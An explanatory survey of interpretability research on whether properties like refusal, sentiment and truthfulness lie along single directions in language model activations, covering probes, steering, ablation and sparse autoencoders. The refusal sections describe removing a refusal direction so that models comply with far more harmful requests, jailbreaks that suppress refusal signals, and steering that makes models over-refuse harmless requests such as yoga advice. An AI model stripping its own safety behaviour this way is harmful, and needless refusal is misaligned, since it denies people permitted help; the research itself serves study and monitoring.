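# Which properties of a language model lie along a single direction, and which are spread across many features

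## What does it mean to say that a property is a single direction?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. While it runs, it turns text into long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of such networks, search those lists for high-level properties, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. A property lies along a single direction if one fixed pattern across the numbers is enough both to detect the property and to change it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent properties in this way, and many of the tools for inspecting and adjusting language models depend on it. Researchers disagree about how far it holds. Refusal, sentiment and truthfulness seem to fit it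 fairly well, while mathematical and code reasoning seem to need a more complicated account.

### From text to activations

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The list stays the same length throughout the model, typically a few thousand numbers. At the start, it holds only general information about the token, without any context from the surrounding text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank", which at this stage could mean either a financial institution or the side of a river.

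The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens (here "water", "mud" or "fish"), and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

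An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. A model with 32 layers produces 3,200 activations when it processes a 100-token review, so anyone who claims to have found sentiment in the activations has to specify which ones.

An activation is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each number. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, usually scaled to length 1. The projection of an activation x onto a direction r, written x·r, measures how far x extends along r. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers pairwise and adding the results, which reduces thousands of numbers to one. When one direction is not enough, researchers use a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions.

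### Six film reviews in two dimensions

Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, and a researcher recorded the activation at the last token of six short reviews.

| Review | Label | Activation x | Projection x·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| "Funny and beautifully shot" | positive | (4, 7) | 8.0 |
| "The best film of the year" | positive | (6, 8) | 10.0 |
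| "Two hours I want back" | negative | (1, 4) | 3.8 |
| "Dull and far too long" | negative | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| "The plot makes no sense" | negative | (3, 3) | 4.2 |

The simplest way to find a direction from these reviews is to take the difference in means. The positive reviews average (5, 7) and the negative ones (2, 3), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The last column shows each review's projection on r. These projections average 8.6 for the positive reviews and 3.6 for the negative ones, and a cut-off halfway between, at 6.1, separates the two groups without error.

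A seventh review has the activation (4, 3). Its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, which is below the cut-off, so we classify the review as negative.

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs, so that x becomes x + a·r, where the researcher picks the number a. With a = 5, the seventh review moves from (4, 3) to (7, 7), and its projection rises from 4.8 to 9.8, well within the range of the positive reviews. In a real experiment, the researcher then reads what the model writes. If the output is consistent with a favourable review, the direction affects the model's behaviour.

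Ablation instead removes the activation's component along r, replacing x with x − (x·r)r. For the seventh review, this gives (4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84), whose projection on r is zero. The other six reviews also end up with a projection of zero. They keep only their positions at right angles to r, where the positive and negative groups overlap and have the same average, −0.2. If the model can still tell good reviews from bad ones after ablation, it must be getting the information from somewhere else. Ablation therefore tests whether the model needs the direction, while steering tests whether the direction is enough to cause a change.

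In this example, zero is lower than the projection of every negative review, so a later layer might well treat an ablated review as extremely negative. Setting the projection to 6.1 instead of zero would avoid that.

Steering and ablation also use different properties of the same vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that adding a difference in means to an activation uses both its length (5 here) and its direction, while projecting it out uses only its direction. When both experiments succeed, people report them as evidence for the same direction, although strictly they support two different claims.

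### Reading directions and writing directions

The other common way to find a direction is to train a linear probe. This is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation x, adds an offset, and labels the example positive if the result, w·x + b, is above zero. Training searches for the weights w and offset b that best classify a set of labelled examples, whereas the difference in means only subtracts two averages.

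Several different probes can sort the same examples equally well. In the table, a probe that uses only the first number, with a cut-off of 3.5, classifies all six reviews correctly. So does a probe that uses only the second number, with a cut-off of 5. The two probes give different answers for the seventh review, whose first number is 4 and second number is 3.

A probe can read a property perfectly without pointing in the same direction as the vector the model adds when that property is present. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses "linear representation" to mean that the model writes properties into the activation by adding vectors, and "linear accessibility" to mean that a weighted sum can read them back out. In its two-dimensional example, a text about a cat adds (0.5, 0.87) to the activation and a happy text adds (1, 0), so a text about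 an unhappy cat has the activation (0.5, 0.87). Projecting that activation onto the "happy" vector gives 0.5, although nobody in the text is happy. The weights (1, −0.58) instead give 0 for the unhappy cat and 1 for any happy text, with or without a cat. To read one property cleanly, a probe has to be at right angles to the vectors that write the other properties.

In more abstract terms, Yao and colleagues say that probe weights and steering vectors behave differently when the axes change. Doubling the first number of every activation in the review table changes the difference in means from (3, 4) to (6, 4), but a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) has to change to (0.3, 0.8) to keep giving the same scores. Probe weights and steering vectors are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length.

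### More directions than dimensions

An activation has a few thousand numbers, but a model has to distinguish more people, places, tones of voice and grammatical constructions than that. If every property needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model could represent only as many properties as an activation has numbers.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network gets around this limit. They trained a very small network to represent five artificial properties in two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose directions pointed opposite ways. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.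 Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for representing more properties than there are dimensions.

The drawback of this arrangement is that properties interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also produces a projection of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the two directions further round. This interference is tolerable as long as properties rarely occur together, and a later thresholding step can remove some of the false signal.

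Higher dimensions have far more room, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a linear probe needs. If there are m properties, of which at most k are present in any one text, then about k² log m dimensions are enough to read each property with a weighted sum, to within a fixed error. They also proved that no arrangement can do much better. A non-linear method could work with about k log(m/k). For a linear probe, doubling the total number of properties therefore adds relatively few dimensions, but doubling the number present at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. So a layer can hold a very large number of single directions, provided that few of the properties are present in any one text.

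Superposition also makes it hopeless to go through a layer one neuron (one number in the list) at a time, since each neuron takes part in a great many properties. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train on a large collection of the model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where the d's are directions from a learned dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions, and the f's are strengths, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Training penalises two things: the squared difference between x and the sum, and the number of strengths that are not zero. Nobody tells the SAE which properties to look for. Each entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength, is an SAE feature. (Much of the literature uses "feature" for properties in general as well, which is a steady source of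 confusion.)

The best-known SAE feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. It activated strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and someone asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Chris Olah writes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that one such dictionary had 13 million features, and he suspected that these were only a small fraction of the model's features.

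### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting a network's learned vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen". There seemed to be a direction that led from male to female words. The evidence was patchy even then. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of these analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

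Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its present form. Each property i has a direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, and the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Two years after the definition appeared, Olah, one of its authors, acknowledged in the Anthropic updates that it conflated two claims. The first is that every property is one-dimensional. The second is that properties are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thinks the second claim matters more. It allows a property to fill a two-dimensional plane, and so have no single direction, while still adding to other properties.

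*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. In the weak form, "some or many" of the properties that a network uses have a direction; in the strong form, "all (or the vast majority of)" these properties do. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought there was considerable evidence for the weak form but warned that it doesn't establish the strong one, since the many successful examples may only reflect which properties researchers chose to examine. In a later review of the essay, Smith wished the title had said "is wrong", and reported that the strong view, once extremely widespread in the field, had become much less so.

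One well-documented counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, if "all" is taken literally. The weak form is hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues observe, a defender can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They therefore stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general, and require any claim about linear representation to specify the model, the place in the model (which layer and which token), the property and the dataset.

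Each of the four can change the answer. People most often leave the property vague. For instance, one study of gender may test whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another tests how a model continues "I asked the nurse a question, and …". Even the way a property is worded can change the result. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned to play the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. When the probes were trained to tell the discs of the player to move from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99% at a middle layer. The information on the board was the same, but only the second description matched how the model represented it.

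Lee and colleagues also want each claim to state whether it concerns *formation* or *use*. A property has formed linearly at some place in the model if there are weights W and an offset b such that W·x + b, where x is the activation at that place, predicts the property with an average error over the dataset below a tolerance fixed beforehand. Probes test this. The model uses the representation if changing the activation along it changes the output as a real change in the property would. Only an intervention such as steering or ablation can test that, because a model may carry information that no later layer uses. For example, a probe that reads truthfulness with 95% accuracy is evidence that the property has formed linearly, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

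### Four meanings of "distributed"

The alternative to a single direction is usually that a property is "distributed", and the word has at least four meanings in this literature.

The oldest sense of "distributed" concerns neurons. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, contrasts it with "local" representation, in which one neuron stands for one concept. In this sense, almost every single direction is distributed. The direction (0.6, 0.8) in the film example uses both available numbers, and a direction in a real model generally has non-zero values in most of its few thousand entries. The individual axes of the residual stream have no special standing anyway. Elhage and colleagues note that one could transform all the vectors and undo the change in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically with quite different axes. People who say that refusal is a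 single direction don't mean that it sits in one neuron, so the dispute is not about whether a property is spread across neurons.

A property may also need several directions. Suppose that praise for the acting and praise for the plot each had a separate direction. If a researcher ablated one, the model could still recognise a good review by the other. Describing such a property requires a subspace, and researchers can test how many directions it needs before reading or ablation stops improving. Often the property can be split into simpler ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. The parts may vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of a place do, or they may never occur together, as with breeds of dog.

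Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional representation irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it in either of those two ways. Their main example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, about 51 degrees apart, Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection on Monday's direction, 0.62, and Wednesday and Saturday are both at −0.22. Telling the days in each pair apart requires a second number. A curved line or surface like this, with the values of a property laid out along it, is called a manifold. Olah is still willing to call it linear because it may lie in a flat subspace and combine with other properties by addition.

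Finally, a capacity may be spread over several steps of computation, so that no activation at any single place contains it. Smith borrows the distinction between explicit and tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may well represent the board explicitly, but it need not have a direction for the rule that knights move in an L-shape. It may only have machinery that produces legal knight moves. Beckmann and Queloz call such machinery a "circuit", a set of connected parts that carry out a procedure. A model that adds two numbers may have a direction that marks the text as an addition problem, and steering along that direction may even trigger the addition, without the direction containing any of the steps that compute the sum.

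The claim is that, for each of refusal, sentiment and truthfulness, one direction at a suitable layer is enough to detect the property, induce it and remove it. Reasoning in mathematics and code is said to have no such direction because it needs many directions, curved arrangements or several steps. The published results tabulated by Lee and colleagues mostly support this split. They list sentiment, refusal and truthfulness as linear, the days of the week as circular, and the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. But the same table lists a linear direction for code that implements addition, and no linear representation, in the two models tested, for the link between a company and its chief executive, which involves little if any reasoning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) also challenges the claim about refusal, reporting distinct directions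 for different kinds of refusal. The split would be undermined if a second or third direction made it possible to detect or control refusal, sentiment or truthfulness much better, or if a single direction turned out to carry reasoning itself and not just the decision to begin reasoning.

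## Is refusal a single direction?

Refusal has been the standard example of a one-direction property since Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). For each model, they computed a direction by taking the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then added this direction to the activations while the model processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused instructions they normally answered. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Google's Gemma 7B normally gave a list, but with the direction added it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The models also refused far fewer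 harmful requests when the direction was removed.

Arditi and colleagues found the same result in every model they tested, although the developers had trained the models to refuse in different ways. They were more cautious than their title suggests, describing the work as an existence proof and acknowledging that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their prompts didn't separate these possibilities, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused. They also did not study other reasons for refusing, such as not knowing the answer, or models that write out their reasoning before they reply.

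### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means gives one direction by construction, so it can't show whether others would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for others. They looked for directions that make refusal steadily more likely as more of the direction is added, and whose removal stops the model from refusing harmful requests but not from answering harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones.

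A cone consists of every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … of a few directions b₁, b₂, … at right angles to each other, in which no weight λ is negative. With the two directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), whereas the subspace spanned by the two directions contains both. The restriction matters because moving backwards along a refusal direction makes refusal less likely, so a negative weight could offset the effect of the positive ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Adding directions from inside these cones made the models refuse harmless requests, just as adding the original direction had.

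Five dimensions is closer to an upper limit than to a count of the parts of refusal. When the researchers drew 256 directions from each cone, more of them had little effect as the number of dimensions rose, and effectiveness fell faster in small models. Larger models may have room for more dimensions because their activations are larger, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, adding dimensions beyond four brought no improvement.

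A four-dimensional cone need not contain four separate mechanisms. If two directions r and v are at right angles (r·v = 0), removing an activation's component along v leaves its projection on r unchanged in that layer. But later layers compute nonlinearly with the changed activation, so the removal can still alter the projection on r there. Suppose an activation is (3, 2), and a later layer adds 1 to the second number whenever the first is above 2. The result is normally (3, 3). If a researcher sets the first number to 0, the later layer adds nothing, and the second number stays at 2 instead of rising to 3.

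Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen in real models. They took a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Suppressing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two directions meet the standard if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

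The search found several refusal directions that roughly met this standard, although each additional one had a weaker effect on refusal. These directions are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are. But the search optimised all of them towards the same target replies, as Wollschläger and colleagues point out, so it could have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

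Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether one direction is enough by adding dimensions until control over refusal stopped improving. They used three methods to build subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction gave nearly all the control that five did. The methods also produced different directions that worked about equally well. This reconciles the 2024 result with the cones, because one direction is sufficient but more than one direction can fill that role.

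Refusals unrelated to safety were harder to control. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything, including a request to explain how nuclear fission differs from fusion, and even five dimensions did not control these refusals reliably. The method could explain part of the difference, because the researchers found the directions for this test by contrasting written refusals with helpful answers, rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. However, the directions from harmful requests didn't fully cover these general refusals either.

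### Refusals for different reasons

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concerned safety or policy, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others covered requests the model had no means of carrying out, questions that treated it as a person, and requests too incomplete to answer. The eleventh kind came from a test of over-refusal, which uses harmless requests that look dangerous.

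The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the eleven kinds of prompt. In Gemma, the typical cosine between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Random variation in the choice of prompts doesn't explain these differences, because directions computed from fresh prompts of the same kind had an average cosine of at least 0.95. The safety and policy directions formed one group, and those for impossible or unclear requests formed another.

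Yet steering along any of the directions had much the same effect. As the researchers added more of a direction, the models refused more harmful and harmless requests, until they refused nearly everything. Geometry makes this less surprising. If eleven directions are all 60 degrees apart, each has a projection of 0.74 on their average, so adding any one of them also adds much of what they share.

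The agreement was closest at high steering strengths, where the models refused almost every request and the directions had little room to differ. At a middle strength, Gemma refused 91–99% of harmful requests with every direction, but it refused anywhere from 38% to 82% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. The direction for unqualified professional advice produced the most over-refusal. On Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rate. The eleven directions are therefore not interchangeable, although "nearly the same trade-off" fairly describes the general pattern.

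The directions differed most in the kind of refusal they produced. When steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, Gemma declined to explain how to steal from an old lady, saying it was an AI and couldn't steal. The direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it didn't understand. Joad and colleagues had another language model sort 25 steered refusals per direction by the reason given. On Gemma, all the refusals from the "person" direction cited the model's own limits, and all those from the professional-advice direction cited safety or ethics. The reasons matched the directions less closely on the other two models, where safety was the most common reason even under the "person" direction (48% of refusals on Llama and 64% on Qwen).

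The researchers used SAEs to find out what the directions had in common. They ranked SAE features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each kind of refusal. In Gemma, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists, depending on the layer, or about 5% of the dictionary's 16,384 features. Joad and colleagues describe these as a shared core, supplemented by a longer tail of features. Some features in the tail are associated with a particular style, such as curt replies of incomprehension or repeated legal disclaimers. Steering with an average of only ten refusal features raised refusals in the same way as before, while random features had a much weaker effect.

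The evidence that a core exists seems stronger than the evidence for its size. Ten of the eleven kinds of refusal drew their harmless requests from the same pool, which by itself makes their feature lists more alike. The core features also don't have fixed meanings. When GPT-4 labelled them using the prompts that activated them most, it labelled one feature as harmful public messages in one combined dataset and as requests for unsupported formats in another.

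Non-safety refusals depend only partly on the safety direction. When the researchers removed that direction, a sizeable share of the refusals of impossible, unclear or person-directed requests remained.

Requests that models refuse for different reasons also tend to be about different things, which complicates comparisons like this one. To control for this, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. A typical set might ask for a phone number. In one prompt the person is fictional, so the model can't know the answer, and in another the person is real but the number is private. The other two prompts make the request answerable with as few changes as possible. The researchers ran these prompts on six models, three of which they had trained further to refuse in both ways.

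The directions for "I don't know" and "I shouldn't" had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is higher than is typical in Joad and colleagues' comparison, which may be partly because the topics were matched. When scaled to length 1, each direction at that layer had a component of 0.92–0.95 along the line midway between the two and 0.32–0.39 at right angles to it.

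A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their safe versions was also 80–86% accurate at spotting questions the model couldn't answer. A probe trained on unanswerable questions was only 58–63% accurate at spotting unsafe requests, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first determines whether to refuse and then determines the reason.

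In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied questions that small models tend to answer confidently but wrongly. Kazei obtained three refusal directions for Qwen3-1.7B, one from a probe, one from an SAE feature and one by optimisation. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing the model's activations along any of them turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like a refusal. Only about a third of these replies continued as real refusals, and the rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening words, without changing its activations, gave the same proportion. In this model, these directions seem to control little beyond how the reply starts.

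### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues could not tell whether their direction represented refusal or harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), separated the two by studying the harmful requests a model accepts and the harmless ones it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a little later because chat prompts have formatting markers after the instruction.

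When the model accepted a harmful request, its representation of that request was close to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but close to those of other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused were close to other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and to other refused requests at the end of the prompt. So the representation at the end of the instruction seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the one at the end of the prompt whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions taken from these two positions was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides.

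Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which they should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

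When Zhao and colleagues described the test on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal direction should have made the model decline to answer. One of the researchers replied that "refusal direction" was mainly a functional name, and that the direction may simply make the model produce words with a sense of refusal. The researcher expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model would sometimes decline and sometimes reply with something close to "No". The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, though a tendency to produce refusing words would fit with what Kazei found.

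Reading harmfulness at the end of the instruction can also mislead. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the instruction's last token explained the projections on such a direction. If harmful and harmless prompts tend to end differently, a difference in punctuation can look like a judgement of harm. This could distort a comparison of activations, but it would not easily explain the changed answer about the cake. *HARC* (2026) also found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and proposes a training method that ties them together.

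Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high, so a monitor that measures harmfulness can still catch them. On Qwen2, a detector of this kind caught 75% of harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did, as one would expect if many different judgements feed into a common decision.

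### Models that reason before they reply

An ordinary chat model must decide whether to refuse by the time it writes the first word of its reply, so the end of the prompt is a natural place to look for the decision. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which can be many sentences long, and the decision could come at any point in it.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies for each chain, then scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For many prompts in all four models, scores varied much less among replies that followed the same chain than among all replies to the prompt, which shows that the outcome depended partly on the chain. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of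 the scores fell to 0.003 once the chain was fixed, so the chain almost completely determined the outcome.

For each model, the researchers then took 32 prompts on which the chain made the most difference, and regenerated the rest of the text after each sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two openings with almost the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model trained to imitate the same larger model, so both may have learned this from it. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was determined gradually over the chain. These results don't show where a typical refusal forms, because the chain mattered unusually much on the chosen prompts.

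A single direction accounts for less of refusal in such models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a difference-in-means direction still influenced refusal in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and that the direction was more entangled with the models' general abilities. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction carried refusal in GPT-OSS-20B across a varied set of requests. For the distilled Llama model, Yang, Meier and colleagues concluded in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) that refusal depends on both the activations and the written chain of thought. The model's earlier sentences become part of its input, so the text can restore a decision that a change to the activations has disturbed. Refusal here is spread over many steps of computation, so a direction at one token cannot capture it.

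### One control, many parts

Refusal does seem to have a shared control, at least in chat models of moderate size that reply at once, though some of its apparent simplicity comes from how researchers measure it. A refusal rate is a single number, so an experiment that only counted refusals would seem to find one control even if a model had eleven unrelated ways of refusing. But unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would be nearly at right angles, and most of the measured ones are not. A probe for unsafe requests also detects unanswerable ones, which would not be expected if the ways of refusing were unrelated.

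Whether those models refuse a harmful request is close to one-dimensional, but why they refuse and how they word the refusal are not. Harmful requests, gaps in knowledge and unclear questions leave different traces in the model. The number of parts may not be fixed, since *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links it to how varied the refusals in training were. A developer who monitors only the shared direction could tell that a model is about to refuse, but not whether it is refusing because of danger or because it lacks the answer. Pushing the model along that direction to make it more cautious would also bring back the refusal to discuss yoga.

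## Are sentiment, emotion and character traits single directions?

Researchers have found directions for sentiment, emotion and character traits that capture a broad contrast but miss much of the detail. Sentiment seems simpler than refusal, because it is easy to picture film reviews on a line from less to more favourable. Emotions and character traits are harder to place on a line. Anger and grief are both unpleasant but quite different, and an assistant can fail its users by being rude or by being too eager to please.

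### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) published the first full case study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used small GPT-2 and Pythia models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. To create examples, they filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with either two positive words or two negative ones.

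They then used five methods to look for a sentiment direction. Two were the difference in means and a linear probe. Two more found the main contrast among the activations without using labels. The fifth, distributed alignment search, looked for the direction along which a change most affected the model's prediction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.03 with any of them.

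The projection also depended on context. In "Don't doubt it", the projection of "doubt" starts negative in the early layers and becomes positive a few layers later. Depending on the method, the projection changed sign by the tenth layer for 78–100% of 27 such negated words.

To test whether the direction affects predictions, Tigges and colleagues ran a model on a positive phrase and a negative one and swapped only their activations' projections onto the direction. Swapping along the direction from distributed alignment search reversed the prediction for every template review. On phrases from real film reviews, it reversed the prediction 53.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the difference-in-means direction and 0.6% for a random direction. The five directions are therefore less interchangeable than their cosine similarities suggest.

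When the search was allowed two or three dimensions, its success rate on the real phrases fell to 49.0% and 39.4% respectively. The extra dimensions probably fitted peculiarities of the template. This is some evidence for a single direction, although that direction still failed to reverse nearly half of the predictions.

Ablation had a larger effect. The researchers chose real reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%, a loss of 76% of the model's accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

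Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the accuracy above chance and nearly half of the total loss. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model had evidently used it to summarise the sentiment so far. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, so almost everything that the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along the one direction.

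Punctuation mattered more when the relevant words were further back. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, Tigges and colleagues changed the model's activations either on the statement or on the full stop after it. Changing those on the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of changing those on the statement when the story continued immediately, and 1.15 times after 22 tokens of irrelevant text.

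Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or only the largest component shared by several more specific ones.

### The rest of the difference between good and bad

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, examined how much a shared sentiment direction leaves out. They used GPT-4o to write 16 texts on each of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, for a total of 3,536. Each event had a good outcome and a bad one. Each outcome had eight versions, one for each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers).

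For each matched pair of texts, the researchers subtracted the activation on the negative text from the activation on the positive one. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction, then tested it on 33 other events in a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model. The average differences for the new events pointed almost the same way as the shared direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. But in a typical single pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference, and the rest lay in other directions.

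Averaging can reconcile these figures. Suppose each of 33 differences has length 1, with a component of 0.5 along the shared direction and one of 0.87 at right angles to it. The shared direction accounts for 0.5² = 25% of the squared length, and removing it leaves 87% of the length. In the average of all 33, the shared component is still 0.5, because it points the same way every time. If the other components point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, and their average has a length of about 0.87/√33 = 0.15. The cosine between the average and the shared direction is 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.15²), or 0.96. So a direction can match the average difference almost perfectly and still miss most of the difference in any one example.

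In the real data, the remaining parts were somewhat related. Du and colleagues removed the shared direction from each new pair and checked which tone's average remainder was most similar to what was left. This identified the tone with an accuracy 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of runs with shuffled labels. For audiences, the margin was 5 to 33 points. Erasing a three-dimensional subspace for tone or audience reduced their measures of this pattern to 46–64% of the original values, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

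Much of what lies outside the shared direction probably comes from the different facts and words that good and bad outcomes involve, rather than from further components of sentiment. Tone and audience explain some of it, but the experiments don't establish how much.

Du and colleagues also tried to change the tone of Llama's writing without changing its sentiment. They asked for a sentence in one tone, such as formal, and steered the model towards a different target tone, such as casual, using a tone vector from which they had removed the shared sentiment direction. GPT-4o, judging blind, compared each resulting sentence with an unsteered one and with sentences steered along a random direction, towards a wrong tone or towards the opposite tone. It chose the sentence steered towards the target tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the rate was 93.6%. Of the sentences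 steered towards the target tone, 98.7% kept the good or bad outcome the prompt asked for.

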